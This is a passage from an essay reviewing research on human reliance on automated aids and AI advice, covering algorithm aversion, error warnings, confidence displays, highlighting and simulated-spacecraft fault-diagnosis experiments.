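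That last finding probably explains the others. Controllers watch the same aircraft on radar that the alert system is tracking, so they can judge a conflict themselves and have less need to comply with the alert. The train controllers before the Fort Totten accident had no comparable view of the track. Five centres are also too few to rule out a modest effect. These alerts were right about half the time, far more often than those in the base-rate example.

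False alerts can be much more common than 47%. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in American en-route centres were nuisance alerts. Their estimates depended partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they can't show how often controllers ignored an alert that mattered. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from eleven months of traffic over West Africa and judged 313 of them false. Controllers there could have ignored every alert and missed only two true ones in almost a year. The absence of a cry-wolf effect at 47% is therefore weak evidence that controllers would keep responding to alerts when nearly all of them are false.

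### People who have seen an algorithm err

People may ignore an alarm simply because its interruptions annoy them. Forecasts don't interrupt anyone, but people still turn away from them after seeing errors. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) described five studies in which people could bet on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. In the first, 361 participants predicted how well business students had done, using the same details from the students' applications as the model. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the correct answers, some made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the answers, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for the next ten students.

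The largest study used a different task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. The model's forecasts were off by about 4.3 places on average, and the participants' by about 8.3. *Reproducing the original findings*, a guide to planning replications, reports the choices of all 1,036 participants, recalculated from the original data.

| What participants had seen before choosing | Chose the model |
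|---|---|
| No forecasts | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 44% |
| Both | 42% |

Overall, 57% of those who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model, compared with 43% of those who had. Seeing their own errors did not put people off their own forecasts. Across the five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one study the difference could easily have been due to chance.

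People were only partly correcting an inflated view of the model. Participants who had seen no forecasts expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. Those who had seen its forecasts expected about 15, which was closer, but they became too pessimistic about its average error. Participants who had seen both sets of forecasts expected the model to be wrong by 6.5 places and themselves by 8.3. Most of them bet on themselves even though, on average, they believed the model was better.

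Seeing a machine make errors can give people a more realistic idea of it in some respects and still lead them to a worse decision about whether to use it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that errors will improve calibration. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform.

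In this study, seeing the model's errors made the forecasts people bet on modestly worse. If the people who chose the model were typical forecasters, the average error rose from about 6.0 places to 6.6. Dietvorst and colleagues had seen weaker results in some earlier, similar studies, so they repeated the airline task with a larger sample and found the effect again.

The design favours disuse because participants had to accept all of the model's coming forecasts or none of them, and could not check a doubtful one. Someone who became more watchful after seeing an error could act on that only by abandoning the model. In most jobs, people can accept some of a machine's answers and examine others, so they may respond to errors less drastically. The studies show that errors can make people abandon a model, but not how many of those people would have kept using it and checked its forecasts if they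 had been able to.

### Why errors put people off

People may be harder on algorithms partly because they think algorithms can't improve. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) tested this explanation in seven preregistered studies and found that people avoided algorithmic advice partly because they assumed that algorithms, unlike people, don't learn from their mistakes. Emphasising that an algorithm could learn made people more willing to use it.

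The size of the error may matter too. In the experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, participants read how far off an AI's or a human forecaster's earlier prediction had been, and aversion to the AI disappeared as its error became smaller. Dietvorst and colleagues also expected that people would keep using a model with a large enough advantage. But *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites research by Renier and colleagues in which people lost trust in algorithms faster than in humans, however serious the mistake was. Perhaps a small error reduces people's trust in an algorithm without making them stop using it.

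People also judge a machine by whether they would have made the same mistake. In two experiments published in 2006, Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson gave people an automated aid for finding targets in a display. For some, the aid erred only on difficult trials. For others, it also erred on trials easy enough for a person to get right. People who saw the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less, disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall. It made little difference whether the errors were misses or false alarms.

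If a colleague can't do the easy cases, it is reasonable to doubt them on the hard ones. But cases that are hard for people aren't always hard for machines, so applying this reasoning to machines can lead people to reject good advice. This is also a problem for designers who want to keep users attentive, because the errors users notice most easily are in cases they could have handled themselves, and those errors may be the most likely to cause disuse. The evidence is mixed, however. A 2026 test with error rates of 10%, 30% and 50% found no significant extra penalty for errors on easy tasks.

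### Algorithm appreciation

People often don't dislike algorithms from the start, despite the name "algorithm aversion". In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and could revise their guess. The researchers told some people that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from other participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged earlier participants' guesses.

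Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A value of 0 means a person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. Someone whose first guess was 143 pounds would move to 152 in the first case and 149 in the second. Similar differences appeared when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result for attraction, and the researchers on average expected people to prefer human advice.

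These results are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and people in Dietvorst's earlier studies who had seen no forecasts also tended to choose the model. If people start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see errors, that supports the view that errors cause disuse. However, Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra in which people continued to prefer a computer's arguments about logic problems after seeing it make mistakes.

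Even people who appreciated the algorithm underused it. The advice about the man's weight was almost perfect, yet the average participant moved their estimate less than halfway towards it. Appreciation also weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, as participants usually did in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. They may resemble the experienced recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment, whose independence was less useful when the AI was nearly perfect.

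### Recent evidence

Two large reviews from 2025 reached different averages. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from about 76,000 people and found a small average aversion to AI among consumers (*d* = −0.21, or about a fifth of a standard deviation). The result depended heavily on context, including what researchers called the AI and what it was for. *AI aversion or appreciation?* combined 442 results from about 82,000 people and found a small preference for AI (*d* = 0.27) when people thought the AI was more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment. Jackson Lu, one of its authors, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people are averse to AI when either condition is missing.

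Under this account, an error could matter by making an AI seem less capable than a person. But an average over many kinds of task is weak evidence of how much a single error changes people's behaviour, because many participants in such studies judge an AI they haven't used. A preregistered experiment in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) has the same limitation. Participants judged answers to economics questions, with varying information about whether a person or an algorithm had written them, and showed no systematic preference for the human answers. This is evidence against a general dislike of algorithms, but Dietvorst and colleagues had not claimed that people have one.

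In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concluded that neither aversion to AI nor appreciation of it describes people well. People sometimes neglect helpful AI because they can't see how it works or want to make their own decisions, and they sometimes rely too much on bad AI. Errors are only one of several causes of disuse, so removing them would not make everyone use a good system.

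The stakes also seem to matter. *When it really matters* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people were less willing to use an algorithm for an important decision, even though they could see that it was better than a human expert. If people generally behave this way, disuse will be most common where it does the most harm. An organisation would also most want its staff to stay alert in those settings, so it might be most tempted to accept or even introduce errors there.

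People already reject a lot of correct automated advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with people at the United States Military Academy at West Point on a task with automated advice. The public rejected correct advice 45.1% of the time and the West Point group 44.4%. The experiment did not test whether seeing errors caused these rejections, so it can't show how much additional errors would increase them. But where people already reject nearly half of the correct advice, a designer who adds errors to make them more sceptical is addressing the wrong problem.

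## The case that users need information about errors, not more errors

A user who sees an unexplained error learns that the machine can be wrong, but not when it is likely to be wrong again. Some researchers therefore want designers to explain where and why a machine fails, and see little use in making it fail more often. They can accept that people stop checking dependable machines and that people abandon machines they have seen err, since they think both happen because people don't know which outputs to doubt.

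### The argument

Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. A user relies on a machine well by accepting its output when it is right, and checking or rejecting it when it is wrong.
2. A user who sees an error without learning its cause trusts the machine less in all cases, including those it gets right.
3. When trust falls in all cases, the user accepts less wrong output but also less right output, and a reliable machine produces far more right output than wrong.
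4. A user who knows where the machine tends to fail can be more careful in those cases alone.
5. Designers can find out where a machine fails by testing it, and can tell users without adding any errors.

If all this is true, information about errors should improve reliance more than extra errors would.

When users can't tell good output from bad, a general fall in trust reduces overreliance but increases disuse. Suppose a machine is right in 90 cases out of 100, and such a user accepts 90% of its output. This user accepts 9 of the 10 wrong outputs and rejects 9 of the 90 right ones. If seeing a few errors lowers the acceptance rate to 70%, the user accepts 7 wrong outputs and rejects 27 right ones. That is two fewer cases of overreliance and 18 more cases of disuse. The change could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong output does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right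 one, which is plausible in aviation or medicine.

The rest of the argument includes claims about people and designers that need evidence. For one thing, designers can describe only the failures they know about, so users will get no help with a weakness that testing missed.

### Knowing why an aid errs

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, studied how knowing why an automated aid might err affects people's trust in it and reliance on it. In three studies, students at Cameron University looked at slides of terrain and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave its answer. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had been told why it might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more.

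The distrust after unexplained errors fits the argument. But the explanation increased trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve them, so an explanation can raise trust in right and wrong outputs alike, just as unexplained errors can lower it. To improve resolution, meaning how well trust separates right outputs from wrong ones, an explanation has to help users judge the aid's answers on particular slides. For instance, students who knew that an aid mistook bushes for people could look harder at slides with bushes and accept its answers on the rest.

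### Errors that users can learn

Whether people can use knowledge of an AI's errors depends on the pattern of the errors. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Beyond Accuracy* with a game in which objects pass along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin classifies each one as defective or not. The player can't judge the objects unaided. For each object, the player either accepts Marvin's answer, gaining 4 cents if it is right and losing 16 if it is wrong, or presses a button that computes the correct answer but earns nothing. Accepting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of an error is below 20%.

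Suppose that 20 of 100 objects are small circles, and that two versions of Marvin are both right 80% of the time. One is wrong about every small circle and nothing else, while the other makes its 20 errors at random. The table shows what a player would earn on average.

| Player's strategy | Marvin is wrong about all small circles | Marvin is wrong at random |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | $0 | $0 |
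| Compute every answer | $0 | $0 |
| Compute for small circles, accept the rest | $3.20 | $0 |

With the learnable pattern, a player who knows about the small circles accepts Marvin 80 times, always correctly. With random errors, Marvin is just as reliable but is worthless whatever the player does.

Real players learned patterns like this one. Bansal and colleagues followed one participant whose Marvin was wrong about small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, the participant began to reject small red circles but kept accepting small blue ones. The participant realised that colour made no difference only after several more losses, and made most of the bad decisions in roughly the first 45 rounds. Across the experiments, players earned more when the errors followed a single rule, such as "red squares", than when they followed two, such as "red squares and small circles". Players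 also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features.

A rule with exceptions was harder to learn. When Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, and always right about the others, players' decisions still improved over time. But when it was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, the share of players choosing correctly stayed near 50%. Knowing the rule was still worth money, since with 20 small circles in 100 objects, a player who knew it would earn about $0.80 on average and one who accepted everything would lose $1.80. Players seem to have failed because the scattered errors hid the rule.

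These results support the claim that people can rely on a machine selectively if they know where it fails. They also complicate the contrast between information and errors, because nobody told the players the rule and they worked it out from the errors. People can therefore learn from errors that follow a simple pattern if they find out about each one immediately. The players might have learned the rule sooner from more errors of the same kind, whereas random errors would have made it harder to see. The experiment may exaggerate how well people learn, since Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to exclude careless ones.

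They concluded that a designer should sometimes choose a slightly less accurate AI if its errors are easier to predict. Their reason was that users can avoid predictable errors more easily, not that errors keep users alert. They also warned that updates can undo what users have learned, because a new version may be more accurate overall but wrong in cases where users had learned to trust the old one.

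*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposed a way for users to learn such patterns with fewer losses. Developers would test an AI and then tell users how well it performs on particular groups of cases. A player who knew about the small circles from the start would have avoided the early losses.

### Warnings that an AI makes errors

Most warnings are much less specific. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested two general warnings in three experiments. Participants classified pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI advised them on the first 60 pictures and was wrong about 10. All 10 had the same mixture of cells, so the errors followed a simple pattern. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

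In the first experiment, one group of students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. In the other two experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment also had a group that worked without the AI throughout. The table shows how often participants misclassified pictures with the mixture that the AI got wrong. Figures for the second experiment are approximate averages over its two versions.

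| | Warned of errors | Told "80% correct" | Told nothing about errors | Never had the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with AI | 13% | 20% | 29% | n/a |
| Experiment 1, afterwards | 7% | 13% | 19% | n/a |
| Experiment 2, with AI | 17% | n/a | 30% | n/a |
| Experiment 2, afterwards | 14% | n/a | 28% | n/a |
| Experiment 3, with AI | 32% | n/a | 35% | 4% |
| Experiment 3, afterwards | 15% | n/a | 24% | 6% |

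In the first experiment, students who had read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer mistakes than uninformed students, but only in the second half of the AI's advice. They did not differ significantly from students who had read "80% correct", so the experiment is weak evidence that the wording matters. The warning helped in the second experiment, but when the third repeated it with more people, the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Even after a warning, people who could classify the pictures almost perfectly on their own followed the AI's wrong advice about a third of the time.

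Participants' estimates of the AI's error rate help to explain this. The true rate was 17%. In the first experiment, the uninformed students estimated it most accurately, at 22% on average, but made the most mistakes. In the third, more than 80% of participants with the AI reported noticing errors, and they put the rate at about 20%. These people were close to calibrated but still accepted wrong advice that they could have seen was wrong.

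This fits the view that users need to know where an AI fails, and suggests that a general warning is a poor substitute for that knowledge. Like an error without an explanation, a general warning makes people somewhat more cautious without directing their caution to the cases where the AI fails. The warning did not make people perform noticeably worse when the AI was right, but most of those pictures were easy, so people had little reason to reject good advice. Vicente and Matute did not test a warning that named the mixture of cells on which the AI failed, which is the kind of warning this view supports.

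### Stated confidence

An AI can give users information about every case by stating how confident it is in each answer. Users can then accept the answers it is confident in and examine the others. This works only if the AI is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. That was true in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, where people were less accurate without the AI's estimates. Users also have to notice the information, which the Royal Majesty's officers failed to do when their GPS receiver lost its signal.

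Even people who see an accurate confidence figure may not give it the right weight. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) reports that people made better decisions when the researchers exaggerated the AI's confidence. Online participants answered two-choice questions in four tasks: dating a painting, recognising a city from a photograph, detecting sarcasm and guessing someone's income level from census data. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was fairly well calibrated before the researchers exaggerated it.

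Participants learned that the advice was about 80% accurate but received no feedback on individual questions. They changed their response only about half the time. This was a mistake on average, because the advice was right in 78% to 90% of cases, depending on the task, while people alone were right in 64% to 73%.

Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model to predict how people would respond to advice, and used it to choose how much to exaggerate. If *c* is the AI's real confidence in the answer it recommends, people saw

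shown confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(*α* × ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)) + *β*))

A larger *β* raises the lowest confidence that users see, and a larger *α* makes the shown confidence rise faster as the real confidence rises, but neither changes the recommended answer. When *α* = 1, users see the real figure if *β* = 0, but if *β* = 1, a real confidence of 55% is shown as 77%, 70% as 86% and 90% as 96%.

Exaggeration improved accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, according to Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022). In a repetition with British participants, the gains were 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. Gains tended to be larger in tasks where the advice was more accurate, because exaggeration makes people follow advice whether it is right or wrong, and more of the advice in those tasks was right.

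This is a problem for the view that accurate information about each case is enough. Participants did better with a misleading guide to when the advice might be wrong than with a reasonable one. In the example with *β* = 1, the gap between the least and most certain advice shrinks from 35 points to 19, so people lost some ability to tell doubtful advice from sound advice. They still did better overall because their main problem was disuse, and they needed to follow the advice more often.

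The result gives even less support to adding errors, which would probably have made these people follow the advice less. It is also weak support for exaggerating confidence in practice. Vodrahalli and colleagues tested no experts, chose tasks in which the advice was usually better than the people receiving it, and did not study how people adapt over time. Users who discovered that "86% sure" meant 70% might stop believing the figures. The researchers accept that exaggeration can mislead users and say their method is not currently suitable for practical use. An honest alternative would be to tell people their own accuracy. Participants knew roughly how accurate the AI was but not how accurate they were, so they could easily have thought they were at least as good.

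### Highlighting likely errors

A long document may contain hundreds of claims, so a single confidence figure for all of it would not help much. Highlighting can show users which sentences to doubt. Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested this, as described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*. Chakraborty (2024), in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, reports that there were 140 participants, all Accenture research professionals. Each had 70 hours to write two summaries of companies, using as much or as little ChatGPT text as they liked and checking any sources they wanted.

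One group saw plain text. A second group saw possible errors in orange and information from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out, shown in blue below the text. A third group saw all of this plus purple highlighting on text that matched the prompt or other sources. The researchers left some errors unmarked to see whether people would notice them.

People with plain text missed 31% more errors than the others in the first summary and 10% more in the second. People with plain text found 17% of the omissions, compared with 54% for people who saw only orange and blue and 48% for people who saw all three colours. The group with all three colours took 43% longer than the plain-text group on the first summary and 61% longer on the second, while the group with only orange and blue did not take significantly longer. The third colour, which marked text that was probably right, therefore added a lot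 of time and did not help people find more omissions.

Highlighting also did not significantly change how much people said they trusted such tools or wanted to use them. This is the best evidence here that people can catch more errors without trusting a machine less, although what people say about trust only roughly predicts what they do.

The highlighting in the experiment was unusually good because people had helped to produce it. A fully automatic tool, like any warning system, would miss some errors and mark some correct text, and users might assume that unmarked text is correct. The value of highlighting therefore depends largely on how well software can identify errors, which is part of the wider question of using AI to review AI output.

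People who saw highlights were no more likely than the others to say they had become more aware of which errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, the MIT researcher Gosline suggests that users may be overconfident about their ability to find errors. Another possible explanation is that participants checked the marked passages but learned little about ChatGPT's errors in general. In that case, highlighting would help only while it was switched on. Players of Bansal and colleagues' game, by contrast, could apply what they learned to the next object.

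### Explanations for and against the advice

An AI can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer, so explanations may not help users judge its answers as well as designers often hope. Vicente and Matute report that some studies found that explanations reduced overreliance, while others found that they increased it. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

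*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested matching the explanation to the user's trust in the AI. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from a list of symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

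Doctors' general trust in the AI affected how they treated its next diagnosis, even though they could see its confidence in that diagnosis. When their initial diagnosis differed from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% if it was higher. This supports the claim that experience shifts overall trust, and shows that stating the AI's confidence for each diagnosis does not fully correct that shift.

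When trust was above 8, some participants saw a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why the AI might be wrong. When trust was below 5, some saw a supporting explanation, which gave reasons why it might be right. Counter-explanations at high trust reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%, and supporting explanations at low trust reduced the rejection of correct advice by 13% to 31%. The researchers simulated the AI in most of these experiments, but also tested the idea with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group. The table covers science questions on which people at first disagreed with the AI.

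| | No explanations | Explanations matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were right, when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Correct advice rejected, when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

The same explanations helped less when participants saw them on every problem, which one would not expect if explanations worked purely by informing people. Constant supporting explanations made doctors' final decisions less accurate than no explanations. When the AI was overconfident, constant counter-explanations made people with high trust do worse than they did without any. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people lost faith in supporting explanations after seeing too many misleading ones, and read counter-explanations less closely once they had become routine. Informing users about possible errors can therefore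 lead them to lose trust or stop paying attention, as too many alarms can.

Applying the method outside an experiment would be difficult. Participants reported their trust after every problem, which few workers would tolerate. The researchers tried to infer trust from earlier interactions instead, but none of their methods identified moments of low or high trust well. Participants also learned the right answer each time, which is rare in real work. High trust can also be justified. If an AI is much better than its user, giving the user reasons for doubt could do more harm than good.

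### Deciding before seeing the advice

Users who answer before seeing the AI's answer can get some information about errors by comparing the two, because a disagreement is a reason to look again. On the two-option science questions, people alone were right 67% of the time and the simulated AI with calibrated confidence was right 71% of the time. If their errors were independent, the AI would be wrong in about 45% of the cases where they disagreed and 17% of the cases where they agreed. People could then focus on checking the disagreements. The benefit would be smaller if the same questions were hard for both.

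Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They compared ordinary AI explanations with three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt the habit of immediately accepting advice. In one design people decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, in another they had to wait for it, and in the third they saw it only if they asked. Among 199 participants, the forcing designs reduced overreliance more than the ordinary explanations did.

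Deciding before seeing the advice is not enough, though. All of Srinivasan and Thomason's participants did so, and the doctors with high trust still gave up their own diagnosis for a wrong one about a quarter of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants also all decided first, and they made too little use of good advice. People may be reluctant to change an answer they have committed to, although neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first.

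Experiments with pauses also raise doubts about how much of the benefit comes from information. Srinivasan and Thomason made some people with high trust wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before they could decide. The pause told them nothing new about the AI, yet it reduced overreliance. People with low trust saw a ten-second message before the answer claiming that the AI was thinking, but this did not reduce how often they rejected good advice. People seem to overrely on AI partly because they don't use information they already have, as when Vicente and Matute's participants followed advice that they could see was wrong. To that extent, those who want errors to keep users attentive have identified a real problem, but a pause can deal with some of it without making the machine worse.

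However, Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. An employer can require staff to use such a design, but someone who is free to choose may switch it off or use a different tool. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, so they may be least helpful to the users most inclined to accept an answer without checking it.

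## Whether seeing one failure helps people catch the next

Errors can protect people from overreliance only if people check more carefully after seeing one. That extra care must last until the next error and cover whatever kind of error it is. Psychologists in Berlin tested this in a series of experiments where students ran a simulated spacecraft with an automated assistant that occasionally failed. An October 2026 study examined a similar question with people supervising an AI coding agent.

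### A simulated spacecraft

AutoCAMS is a computer simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. Its subsystems automatically keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set ranges. Now and then a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a sensor that gives false readings. An alarm comes on, and the operator has to work out what has failed and choose the right repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, and if the operator chose the wrong one, the fault remains. Meanwhile, the operator has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

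When a fault occurs, an automated aid called AFIRA raises the alarm, gives a diagnosis and lists the actions needed. Its most automated version also carries out those actions once the operator agrees. Operators can check a diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which then shows its readings for ten seconds. AFIRA can miss a fault, which can lead to an omission error, or give a false diagnosis, which can lead to a commission error.

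The researchers worked out which readings an operator needs to confirm each diagnosis, usually two to four, and the computer recorded which of them each person opened. This gave them a standard for measuring complacency, which Moray and Inagaki had found missing from the 1993 experiments on constant and varying reliability. The standard defines a complete check but doesn't establish whether one is worth the effort every time.

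### Seeing failures and hearing about them

Warning people that automation can fail is easier than showing them failures, so showing them is worthwhile only if it does more than a warning would. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) compared the two in an experiment with 24 people. Some participants saw the diagnostic aid AFIRA fail during training, while others only heard that it might. Those who had seen failures later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but still not completely. When AFIRA later gave a false diagnosis, 21% of the participants accepted it, and they tended to be people who had been checking less all along.

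In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey made a similar comparison using misses. They recruited 24 engineering students and analysed the results of 23. All the students were told that AFIRA could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, AFIRA missed two of the ten faults for one group, and the experimenter gave feedback to make sure the students knew. For the other group, it handled all ten correctly. Both groups then worked for 100 minutes, during which there were 14 faults. AFIRA missed the 10th and 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

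| | Only warned | Warned and saw misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while AFIRA was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings opened before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Accepted the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Students who had already seen AFIRA miss faults were much better at catching its first miss in the test. With only about ten people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. By the second miss, the students who had only been warned had caught up, presumably because they had now experienced a miss themselves. AFIRA handled two faults correctly between the misses, so the effect of that experience lasted through at least two successes. The second missed fault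 was probably not just easier to spot, because the students who had seen misses before the test did no better on it than on the first.

By the time the false diagnosis came, every student had worked through at least two misses, one of them on the fault just before. About three-quarters accepted the false diagnosis anyway, whichever training they had received. They had learned from the misses to watch the readings when AFIRA reported nothing, but not to check the diagnoses it gave. The students who rejected the false diagnosis had checked more carefully from the start, opening 89% of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it.

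Manzey, Bahner and Hüper reported the reverse pattern in 2006. People who saw false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more closely, but they did not look at the readings more often when there was no alarm. Bahner and colleagues consider it a good sign that the effect was limited to the function that had failed. This result contrasts with Muir and Moray's earlier finding that distrust of one function spreads to others.

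Because the effect is this specific, occasional errors may not make users generally watchful. An operator who has learned to notice when the automation misses a fault may be no better prepared for bad advice. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function.

A 2016 experiment by Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell suggests that training with one kind of automation failure may do little to help people catch another. The researchers trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control system. The automation was fully reliable for some, missed faults for others, and misdiagnosed faults for the rest. A week later, everyone worked for three hours with automation that failed in both ways. People who had trained with misses showed very high automation bias when they encountered a false diagnosis. They may have learned that the automation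 sometimes missed faults but that any diagnosis it gave could be believed. Differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the test.

Across all the groups, false diagnoses led to many more operator errors than misses did. A false diagnosis gives the operator something plausible to act on, and an operator who accepts it may stop looking for the real fault. AI-generated text and code pose the same problem, because an AI system that makes an error usually gives a finished answer rather than no answer.

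### How trust and checking recover

The Berlin researchers expected failures to have a stronger effect than successes, partly because of work on trust by John Lee and Neville Moray. In an experiment published in 1992, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, choosing between automatic and manual control as faults occurred. Even a single failure could reduce an operator's trust considerably. Lee and Moray then used time-series analysis to model how trust changed from one period to the next. They explained the choice of automatic control by self-confidence as well as trust, since people who distrust the automation may still use it if they doubt their own ability to run the plant.

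Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, explain that Lee and Moray's model needed information only from the current and previous periods. Adding earlier periods did not improve its fit. A fault could still affect trust for several periods, because trust in each period depends partly on trust in the one before. Suppose a fault lowers someone's trust by 20 points and 60% of any shortfall carries over to the next period. Without further faults, the shortfall would be 12 points after one period, about 7 after two and about 4 after three. The model can explain this gradual recovery without including a separate memory of the fault.

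Raeth and Reising built a longer memory into their own model of pilots' trust, partly because they thought old failures would matter more in combat. They were designing a cockpit demonstration and had no new evidence that pilots remember faults in this way.

If checking depended only on trust, it would fade too. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested this with 88 engineering students and the version of AFIRA that carries out repairs. All the students heard that AFIRA was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses. For half of them, the first diagnosis of the session was false. AFIRA then gave either 5 correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours, and then a false one. The table shows how many students accepted that last false diagnosis.

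| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| One false diagnosis at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

One early failure reduced the share who accepted the final false diagnosis from 20% to 5%, a statistically significant difference. In the two-hour groups, students' trust dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. However, the difference in checking did not shrink significantly over the two hours. Students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had not. On average, those who had seen it took no longer to deal with a diagnosis.

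This is some of the best evidence that a failure can help. People kept checking even after they regained their trust, so their care did not depend on continued distrust. The students could examine each diagnosis before deciding, unlike the participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, who had to accept all of a model's forecasts or none.

The evidence that the benefit lasts is weaker than the totals suggest. Nearly all of the reduction in errors came from the half-hour groups, in which the final failure followed only five successes. After 20 successes, two students who had seen an early failure accepted the false diagnosis, compared with three who had not seen one. The case for a lasting effect therefore rests on the readings that students opened. Two hours is also short compared with the three and a half years during which the Royal Majesty's officers received accurate positions. *Misuse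 of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already described the same 88 students, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

The table also doesn't support the idea that people grow steadily more careless the longer a system works without failing. Among students who had seen no failure, fewer accepted the false diagnosis after 20 successes than after 5, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

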